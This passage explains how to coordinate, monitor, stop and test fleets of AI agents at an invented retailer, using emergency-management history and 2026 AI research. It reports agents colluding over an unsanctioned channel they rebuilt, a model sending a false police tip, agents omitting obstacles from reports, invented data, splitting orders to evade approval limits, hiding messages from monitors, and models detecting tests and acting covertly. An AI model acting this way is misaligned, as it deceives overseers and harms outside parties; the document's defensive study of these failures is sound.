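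The committee concluded that the White House had plenty of information but "failed to de-conflict varying damage assessments". Ken Rapuano, the deputy homeland security adviser, told the committee that an earlier report from the Army Corps of Engineers had not confirmed a breach and that "this was just Marty's observation". He also argued that confirmation would have changed nothing, because rescue work was already under way and nobody could repair the levees overnight.

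The committee disagreed, because confirming the breach could have started the evacuation earlier. The first federal order for buses came on Tuesday, from a FEMA official at the Superdome stadium who saw the water reach the building. The committee did not get all the White House documents it asked for, so its account of who knew what is incomplete.

Information also failed to travel down. Two senior FEMA officials said they continually sent situation reports up to the operations center and got nothing back. In Alabama, the federal health department activated a national medical programme without telling the state. That took away 200 hospital beds the state thought it had, and state officials kept sending patients to them.

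After Hurricane Katrina, rescuers saved tens of thousands of people, but in the first days nobody commanded the local, state and federal teams together. Scott Wells of FEMA said senior Coast Guard officers refused to meet with FEMA and the state for joint operations. He also said Louisiana's officials had been too busy with the evacuation to help FEMA draft a search and rescue plan before the storm. Captain Bruce Jones, who ran the Coast Guard's air operations, thought his service and the National Guard had coordinated well enough in the air, and that having two commands divided the work effectively.

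Both men may be right, because the worst failure that *A Failure of Initiative* describes came after the rescues. The rescue services had done little to coordinate where they took people, and some victims spent days in shelters or on high ground without food or water. A helicopter crew could complete its own task by leaving a family on a dry road, just as the retailer's agents completed theirs.

Alabama had a shared record that worked. Counties entered requests in a program called EM 2000, and the state used it to assign each request to an agency and track its progress. When police in Mobile asked for search and rescue vehicles at 9:30 p.m. on the day of the storm, the database showed the task complete at 10:41. Tracking a request did not ensure that it was met quickly. The database showed that a county's request for four FEMA staff, made the same day, stayed open until 21 September.

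The storm hit Alabama less hard, so Alabama's success is not a fair test of the software. In Louisiana, most local emergency offices lost their communications, and the state could not hold another conference call with them for 11 days. The retailer should therefore run its common operating picture on different servers and a different network from the checkout, or it may lose both at once.

The common operating picture should also record each contradiction as a separate entry. If one source reports a breach and another reports none, the entry should show both reports, with their times and origins, and name a person to find out which is right by a set time. On the day of the storm, nearly nine hours after the Weather Service had reported a breach, the 6 p.m. report gave a single preliminary answer and noted that an assessment was pending.

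### Whether one shared display is enough

Planners often propose a single shared display to fix such failures, so that everyone has the same up-to-date facts in an emergency. The idea resembles the blackboard architecture, which AI researchers described in 1980. In that design, specialised programs post what they know in a common store and read what the others have posted, all with equal access.

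In *The Common Operational Picture as Collective Sensemaking*, Wolbers and Boersma (2013) object to treating a common operating picture as a warehouse from which anyone can collect information. Police, fire and medical services may draw different conclusions from the same entry, so they have to negotiate what it means as well as share it.

The levee reports partly support each side. Bahamonde's written account reached the White House about five hours after his telephone call, and a shared display could have removed most of that delay. Officials took another six and a half hours to accept what he had reported. A display would have done little to shorten that time, because the officials already had his account.

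At the Superdome, National Guard and police officers were in the same building and could talk face to face, so lack of information was hardly the problem. Afterwards, each force said the other had been in charge.

Copies of one model probably interpret a word in much the same way, so agents may have less to negotiate, but their instructions can still give the word different meanings. The deployment agent might mark a server "ready" once it has installed the new checkout, while the reliability agent takes "ready" to mean that the server can accept customers. Incident command's rule of common terminology is meant to prevent this confusion, and the retailer's software can enforce it by refusing entries that don't use the defined terms.

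Even with a shared definition, teams can disagree about how much a fact matters. If pages take three seconds to load, finance may see a night of low spending while operations sees an emergency. The managers can agree on a threshold for cases they foresee. For other cases, the supervisors have to talk while both look at the shared picture, then record their decision so that the agents can follow it.

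### Facts that only one agent has

Discussion can also fail if no agent mentions the fact that matters. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and then voted. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also had facts that the others didn't have, and together these showed that the other option was better.

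Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%, so the groups had trouble pooling the facts, not weighing them. Anthropic points out that people in groups also fail to share what only they know, or stop pressing it once the others seem to agree.

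A shared record might close much of this gap by letting every agent read all the facts. Anthropic did not test this, and some teams in Paliskara and colleagues' clinic failed even when one agent had everything it needed. The retailer could require each agent to post its facts before any agent states a preference, and use a program to list the facts that came from only one source. An agent would still have to realise that a fact was relevant before posting it.

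A shared picture can also collect false reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so it could have noticed that one scout kept contradicting the others. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

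Telling agents to be more sceptical would help with the lying scout, but it would hurt in the voting experiment, where the group had to believe the one agent with an unfamiliar fact. Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from interested parties yet protect a lone witness. In practice, the retailer can show where each entry came from and how often that source has been right. If the server software and the payment company both report that customers can pay, the engineer has better evidence than if two agents repeated the same log.

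### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formalisation. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional advice on priorities from a researcher. It contains about 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines.

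Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group whose platform solved the problem, adds that the agents had duplicated each other's work.

The platform, Prove2Me, keeps a graph of all the statements the proof needs. When an agent splits a statement into smaller ones, the graph links them, and any agent can ask which unproved pieces are ready to work on. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for a result and avoid proving it again. Agents can use the graph to answer most of the five questions for every theorem, and it outlasts any one agent's memory.

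Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of a run by AI agents, shows that a shared plan can go out of date within a day while the list of proved theorems stays accurate. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan estimated that the rest of Mazur's theorem, one major part of the work, would take "1–3 weeks". The agents finished it at about 9:40 that evening. Someone shortened the estimate in the plan at about 3:30 p.m., but a Claude agent had reached the shorter figure earlier in the day. Anyone who scheduled other work by the written plan would have been badly wrong. The platform recorded the finished proof at once, and three agents noticed within four minutes.

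Agents also checked one another's entries. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually tested whether it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. On the fourth day, one agent questioned a colleague's estimate that a lemma would take days. The agent found that the proof depended on another theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

The second project had far more agents and a much simpler shared record. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how, in November, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output tokens and a seventh of the length. They had no Prove2Me and no researcher directing them. One agent led, and the other 999 took work from it. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work.

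Anthropic also added several safeguards. Each agent worked on its own virtual machine without internet access and could reach the shared database and code only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the team's actions separately.

The November run shows that a general-purpose database can keep 1,000 agents working on one proof, at least when someone has already laid out the main steps. It doesn't show that a database works as well as a graph, because the November agents ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first project. They also received a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), which served part of the graph's purpose.

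Shared records may matter less for work that divides into independent pieces. In another Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. With Mythos Preview as the model, they found 266 flaws, while separate agents using about a quarter as many tokens found 21. But the separate agents were confined to the programs' core code, and half of the 266 flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

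Proofs are an easy case for a common operating picture. Lean checks each proof, so an overconfident agent cannot record an unproved theorem as proved. A proved theorem also stays proved, whereas a count of checkout servers may be out of date in a minute. All the agents have the same goal, and a failed attempt harms nobody outside the project. People still need to know that Lean has checked the right statement, so Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the final theorem matched the standard version.

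The retailer has no equivalent of Lean to prove that "the checkout is working", but it can replace such entries with test results. For example, a program could place a small order every minute and record whether the payment went through. That record is less likely to be wrong than an agent's opinion.

### Missing obstacles and late discoveries

An agent's report can mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions but did not eliminate them.

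The "obstacles and unknowns" field in the decision record is an instruction of this kind. The retailer can back it up by having the software list every error and refusal the agent met, next to the agent's own account. If the log shows that the agent was refused access to the marketing calendar but wrote "none", the record should go to a person. This won't catch an obstacle the agent never ran into, because an agent that didn't think to check the calendar leaves no error in any log.

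Complete records are also of little use if nobody checks them in time. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case in July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

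Spot checks are unlikely to find a single action like that. If a reviewer reads a random 2% of the retailer's records, one bad action has a 98% chance of escaping. An agent that makes the same mistake 50 times will probably be caught, since the chance that the reviewer sees at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Rare actions therefore need their own rule. The retailer could send all traffic to outside websites through a gateway, as in the November project, and alert a supervisor the first time an agent contacts a new site. The supervisor would then learn within minutes if an agent unexpectedly sent a message to the police. The alert would not help if the agent sent something false to a site it uses every day, such as a courier's claims page. The retailer also cannot always rely on the recipient to complain, because the recipient may not know that an AI agent sent the message.

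### When a shared channel spreads bad conduct

Agents that read one another's notes can pick up bad habits from them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article by Anderson for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses agents that coordinated serious misconduct while OpenAI was testing them. They used a channel that nobody had given them for that purpose, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI once cleared the channel without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

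It is unclear how strongly the channel influenced the agents. Anderson notes that they probably found it only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mostly have given them an excuse. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for those tests. A 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues found that this kind of spread is currently easy to reduce, though Anderson suspects that realistic cases are hard to simulate.

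A company's official picture could have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the reliability agent writes in its notes that agents can skip claims when the shop is busy. Other agents may read this as a rule, and by the end of the evening half the agents may be trying to work without claims. The retailer can state in every agent's instructions that notes are information and that only people can change the rules, through the register. The servers will still reject unclaimed changes, but the retailer depends on the agents' judgement for conduct that no server checks.

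Short fields with fixed choices limit bad advice more than free text does, but they also limit useful warnings. The retailer would probably not have written an option that covered the marketing calendar.

An AI monitor can read the notes. Anderson recommends that it use a different model from the one behind the agents it watches, preferably from a different family. A monitor based on the same model may accept the same bad reasoning. The monitor should read the whole channel, because agents can divide a harmful task into parts that each look innocent. Even so, agents may communicate in places the monitor doesn't read, such as file names. Anderson also warns that when training rewards bad behaviour, adding another AI grader may teach models to hide it. The retailer buys its models and has no control over their training.

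It does control the log of what each agent has read. If a supervisor finds a harmful note at 4:00, they can use the log to find within seconds which agents opened it and every change those agents have made since. Without the log, the supervisor would have to suspect all 60 agents.

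## Stopping, rehearsing and measuring the arrangement

A supervisor who has traced a harmful note to the agents that read it still has to stop those agents, because they may be acting on it. The retailer therefore needs commands that stop one agent, a group or the whole fleet. The command for one agent makes the servers reject its requests and pauses the program that runs it. A group might be every agent that opened the note, or every agent that the register allows to change the checkout servers. Stopping the whole fleet makes sense when nobody can tell which agents are at fault, for example after an intruder has broken into the system that hands out claims.

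Some agents start helpers, which may keep running after the agent that started them stops. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends passing the stop signal to every helper and limiting how long each agent can run, in case the signal never arrives. Reviewers also need the authority to stop agents, since otherwise they can approve actions but cannot really intervene.

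At the retailer, any supervisor should be able to stop an agent without asking anyone. Restarting it should require approval from the person accountable for each resource it changes, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a premature restart.

### An orderly stop

Suppose the refund agent sends the money for each refund, then marks the order as refunded. If someone stops it between those two steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so the agent may pay again when it restarts. Giving each refund a unique number would let the payment company reject the duplicate.

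Stopping an agent also ends its useful work. If the reliability agent stops just before a rush of orders, nobody adds servers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cyber security agencies, recommends that agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. It also recommends keeping part of a system working when another part fails. The retailer could do both by having a simple program keep 20 checkout servers running whenever the reliability agent is off.

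An orderly stop avoids most of this damage. Suppose checkout pages begin to fail at 2:00 and the duty engineer stops every agent that can change the checkout servers or the customer database:

1. **No new claims.** The system refuses new claims from these agents and ends their existing ones at 2:10.
2. **Finish or undo.** The deployment agent is halfway through the third of five servers and completes it. The records agent saves the address it is correcting and leaves the other 80. If an agent cannot finish by 2:10, the system runs the inverse action.
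3. **Confirm the state.** A program compares the servers and the database with the decision records. It finds three servers on the new version, 17 on the old one, and one address change without a record.
4. **Hand over.** The duty engineer receives this list and accepts responsibility for it by name.
5. **Restart in stages.** The agents return a few at a time, with lower limits at first.

If the new version may be causing the failures, the engineer should undo the installation instead of letting the agent finish it. The engineer also needs a command that cuts off an agent at once, for cases where there is no time for an orderly stop. Reid and colleagues mention one such case, in which an alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete all her emails. After an agent is cut off, someone else has to repair whatever it left half done.

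Confirming the state can matter more than stopping the agents. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. According to Reid and colleagues, the agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Pausing and restarting the agents would probably not have helped, because the file and their memories would have remained. At the retailer, the engineer should remove false entries from the shared record and from the agents' notes before any agent restarts.

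### Transfer of command and demobilisation

Emergency services have rules for handing over command and for ending an incident. In a transfer of command, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, face to face if possible, and everyone learns when the change takes effect. Only one person, or one unified command, is in charge at any time. Planners start preparing for demobilisation, the planned release of crews and equipment, well before the incident ends. Each crew checks out so that nobody relies on crews or equipment that have already left.

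The retailer can copy most of this. The handover needs a time and a named person, and each stopped agent should give up its claims and passwords. What an agent read before a pause may be out of date when it resumes, so it should read everything again before it acts.

Agents should restart in stages after a stop. If all 60 restarted together, their requests could overwhelm the system that grants claims, much as a backlog of expired leases slowed AWS's recovery from its DynamoDB outage. The retailer could first let the agents read and propose changes without making any. The security and reliability agents would then resume making changes, and the cost agent would resume last, since missing a night of savings does little harm.

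### Rehearsing with seeded conflicts

A seeded conflict is one that testers create on purpose, so they know in advance what the correct result is. The retailer can run most of them on a copy of its checkout and customer database. Five tests would cover the main parts of its arrangement:

| Test | Set-up | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory orders | Tell the cost agent to keep the servers at least 50% busy and the reliability agent to keep them at most 40% busy | The software reports the contradiction before either agent changes anything, keeps 20 servers, and sends both targets to the head of operations. The agents do not settle on 18. |
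| Stale plan | Pause the deployment agent after it has read which version each server runs, then let another program install a newer version | The servers refuse the late change, and the agent reads the versions again. No server goes back to an older version. |
| Crashed agent holding a lease | Shut down the deployment agent halfway through server 2 | The lease expires on time and frees the untouched servers. Server 2 stays out of use, the release manager gets an alert, and the servers reject the agent if it resumes under the old lease. |
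| Harmless changes with a harmful joint effect | Have the reliability agent add servers during a large batch of address corrections | Within two minutes, a program detects that pages take more than two seconds to load and pauses the batch. The new servers keep running. |
| Reviewer who does not answer | Send a disputed refund to a reviewer whose telephone is off | After five minutes the case goes to the deputy. The refund stays on hold until somebody decides, even if the deputy does not answer either. |

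Before running the fourth test, testers should make each of its two changes separately. If the batch alone slows the pages, testers can't learn anything about the combination from the test.

The set also needs harmless overlaps that should trigger no alert, such as two agents reading the same list of servers. Without them, software that raised an alert at every action would pass. Reid and colleagues suggest also adding faults between agents, including delayed replies, corrupted results and tools that contradict each other. Testers then measure whether the fleet confines the fault, spreads it or recovers from it.

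The people who review cases need tests too. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. For old cases, where nobody planted an error, reviewers can first establish the right answer with plenty of time. Comparing those answers with decisions made at the normal workload shows how much the workload reduces accuracy. The retailer has to make sure that no money goes out if a reviewer approves a planted refund request.

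### Six measures

These are the measures for normal operation, with figures from an invented week in which the retailer's agents made 40,000 changes to shared resources:

| Measure | Definition | Invented week |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per thousand actions | Known conflicts ÷ actions × 1,000 | 56 conflicts, or 1.4 per thousand |
| Share detected before harm | Conflicts that software caught before they affected customers, money or data ÷ known conflicts | 42 of 56, or 75% |
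| Time to detection | Time from the second conflicting action to the alert; zero if the software blocked that action | Half within 20 seconds, the slowest after three hours |
| False alarm rate | Alerts that turned out to be harmless ÷ all alerts | 126 of 180, or 70% |
| Time to a human decision | Time from sending a case to recording the decision | Half within six minutes, one in ten over 25 |
| Work lost | Agent time spent waiting or repeating work ÷ all agent time | 90 of 1,500 hours, or 6% |

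The first figure can mislead, because it is also low when the software misses most conflicts. Seeded conflicts help correct it. The software raised 54 correct alerts that week, and customers reported two more conflicts. If the software catches 90% of seeded conflicts, and real ones are about as easy to detect, there were probably 54 ÷ 0.9 = 60 real conflicts, of which about four went unnoticed.

Other figures can easily improve without the arrangement working any better. Reviewers who approve everything decide quickly, so the retailer should report the time to a decision next to the share of planted errors the reviewers caught. Agents that always queue have no conflicts but finish little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose measuring how long the whole task takes, how many agents can work at once without blocking one another, and how often agents have to start again.

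### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the retailer runs 300 seeded conflicts and its software detects every one. If the software really misses a share p of such conflicts, and the tests are independent, the chance of this clean result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%. A miss rate of 1% or more would therefore give a clean result less than one time in 20, so the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean tests. If the software misses one conflict in the 300 tests, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

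A miss rate of 1% can still matter. With 20 conflicts a night, the software would miss one every five nights on average.

The 300 tests may also be far from independent. If they are the five tests above, each run 60 times, the bound for any one type of conflict is no better than about 4.9%. This figure matters if most of the retailer's real conflicts are of one type, such as changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. In the worst case, the software either always catches a given type or always misses it. The 300 runs then amount to five observations, and the bound would be 45% even if the retailer had picked the five types at random from all those it faces. Testing a wider variety of conflicts would teach the retailer more than repeating the same five.

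Clean tests, however many there are, give no evidence about a type of conflict that nobody thought to seed. The results also apply only to the agents that took part. A different instruction or a new tool can change how agents behave together, so the retailer should repeat the tests after every such change.

### From simulation to live work

For ideas about what else to seed, the retailer can use Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It covers agents that one organisation controls and describes six ways in which they can fail together. The examples are the report's own and, like the retailer, invented:

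| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Other agents build on one agent's error | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K, and other agents order materials and book trucks for them |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A message loses or changes its meaning | An engineering agent calls a damaged substation "stable", and a publicity agent tells residents that power is back |
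| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same input | Five fraud-detection agents all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a claim because others have accepted it | A panel adopts the first agent's marketing plan and ignores better ones |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to allow for what the others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises the price by 250% |
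| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents with separate targets do worse together | An agent splits large orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid another agent's $10,000 approval limit |

The retailer's five tests cover parts of the last two modes and very little of the others. The retailer could also plant a false sales figure and count how many agents act on it, or send one suspicious email to six copies of the security agent. Where its register caps only the size of each change, an agent could get around the cap by splitting a large change into smaller ones, as with the split orders. The register would also need to cap the total, as it already does for the cost agent's shutdowns.

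The 2025 report recommends testing in four stages: simplified simulations, tests in an isolated but realistic copy of the system, a small pilot that does real work under extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the one before, the organisation should find out why before going further. A pilot can hide coordination problems if the extra supervisors quietly fix them, and the problems then return once the supervisors leave.

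Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying failure rates from a simulation by a safety factor. If the simulation fails 1% of the time and the retailer uses a factor of three, it should plan for 3% in live work. The less realistic the simulation, the larger the factor should be, but choosing the number is a matter of judgement.

Official guidance from 2026 mostly agrees with this approach but is more cautious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents more access and independence in steps, and taking some back after failures. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. If the retailer followed this strictly, it would not let agents change its checkout or customer database, but it could still use them for test machines and old backups.

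There is little evidence about how well any of this works in practice. Reid and colleagues (2026) describe a wide gap between what tests cover and what happens in real use, and say data on real failures is scarce. Public databases record the dramatic cases, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database. The smaller failures that companies find themselves would be more useful for choosing which faults to seed in rehearsals, but companies seldom publish them.

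### Why inquiries repeat their recommendations

Tests and incidents are useful only if the organisation changes something afterwards. Kevin Pollock's 2013 review of UK emergencies since 1986 found that inquiries kept making the same recommendations, on matters such as communication and training. In 2017, the emergency services in Manchester again failed to share vital information, although an exercise the year before had shown that the police duty officer had too much to do.

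Inquiries study responses that went badly, so Pollock's evidence cannot show how often services learned a lesson and avoided a disaster. Communication is difficult in any emergency, so problems with it might appear in many reports even if services improved steadily. But the exercise in Manchester is hard to explain in either of these ways, because people had identified the specific problem and did not fix it.

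Emergency planners distinguish a lesson identified from a lesson learned. After the night-long loop, the retailer could make the head of operations responsible for changing the register by Friday so that it rejects any two targets that no number of servers can meet together. If the retailer only wrote that "departments should coordinate their targets better", nobody could tell whether they had done so. The test with contradictory orders should fail on the old register and pass on the new one. The retailer then keeps the test and reruns it whenever it changes a model or an instruction, in case the fault returns.

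When agents act differently from run to run, a single pass after a fix is weak evidence that the fix worked. The retailer should repeat the failed test several times with the fix and several times without it. Paliskara and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their group food orders, and found that more of the failed orders succeeded when checkout was blocked until an agent had read its messages than when they were simply rerun.

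The same principle applies to equipment, such as the shared radio channel that Greater Manchester's control rooms now test every day.

### Agents that recognise a test

All these results could be too optimistic if agents behave better when they recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which kind each one was. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model in each company's closed family did best, so models released since are probably better still.

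A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may not think about the difference unprompted, or act on it. Evidence is mixed on whether a model's written remarks about being tested affect its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) and found at most small effects on their answers. One possible explanation is that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, a finding by Nayan and colleagues reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

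*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one leading model was misaligned, because references to being tested appeared so often in the model's output that the results seemed unreliable.

Recognising a simulation can also make agents behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may take a harmful action because it has detected that its actions have no real consequences. An agent that carelessly shuts down servers in the retailer's copy might be more careful with the real ones.

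This problem affects the retailer less than it affects a laboratory studying a model's intentions, because much of the retailer's arrangement does not depend on intentions. A server that rejects changes made under an expired lease will do so whether or not the agent suspects a test. Testers can check this by replacing the deployment agent with a short program written to break every rule. If the servers and alerts stop that program, they should also stop a real agent that makes the same requests.

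The test with contradictory orders depends more on how the agents choose to behave, because they could privately settle on 18 servers. The retailer can make this test harder to recognise by replaying a real evening's orders, keeping the usual server names, and avoiding convenient details such as a customer called Test. The software that Li and colleagues released could help by measuring how easily models identify a given set of tests. Asking the agents whether they noticed is less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

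The retailer can also create a few small conflicts in the live system, using test customer accounts and changes it can reverse. Finally, it can compare test records with those from ordinary nights. If agents skip a claim once in 1,000 actions during tests but 20 times in 1,000 during live work, the tests are a poor guide to how agents behave in live work, whether because the agents recognised the tests or because the tests were too easy.
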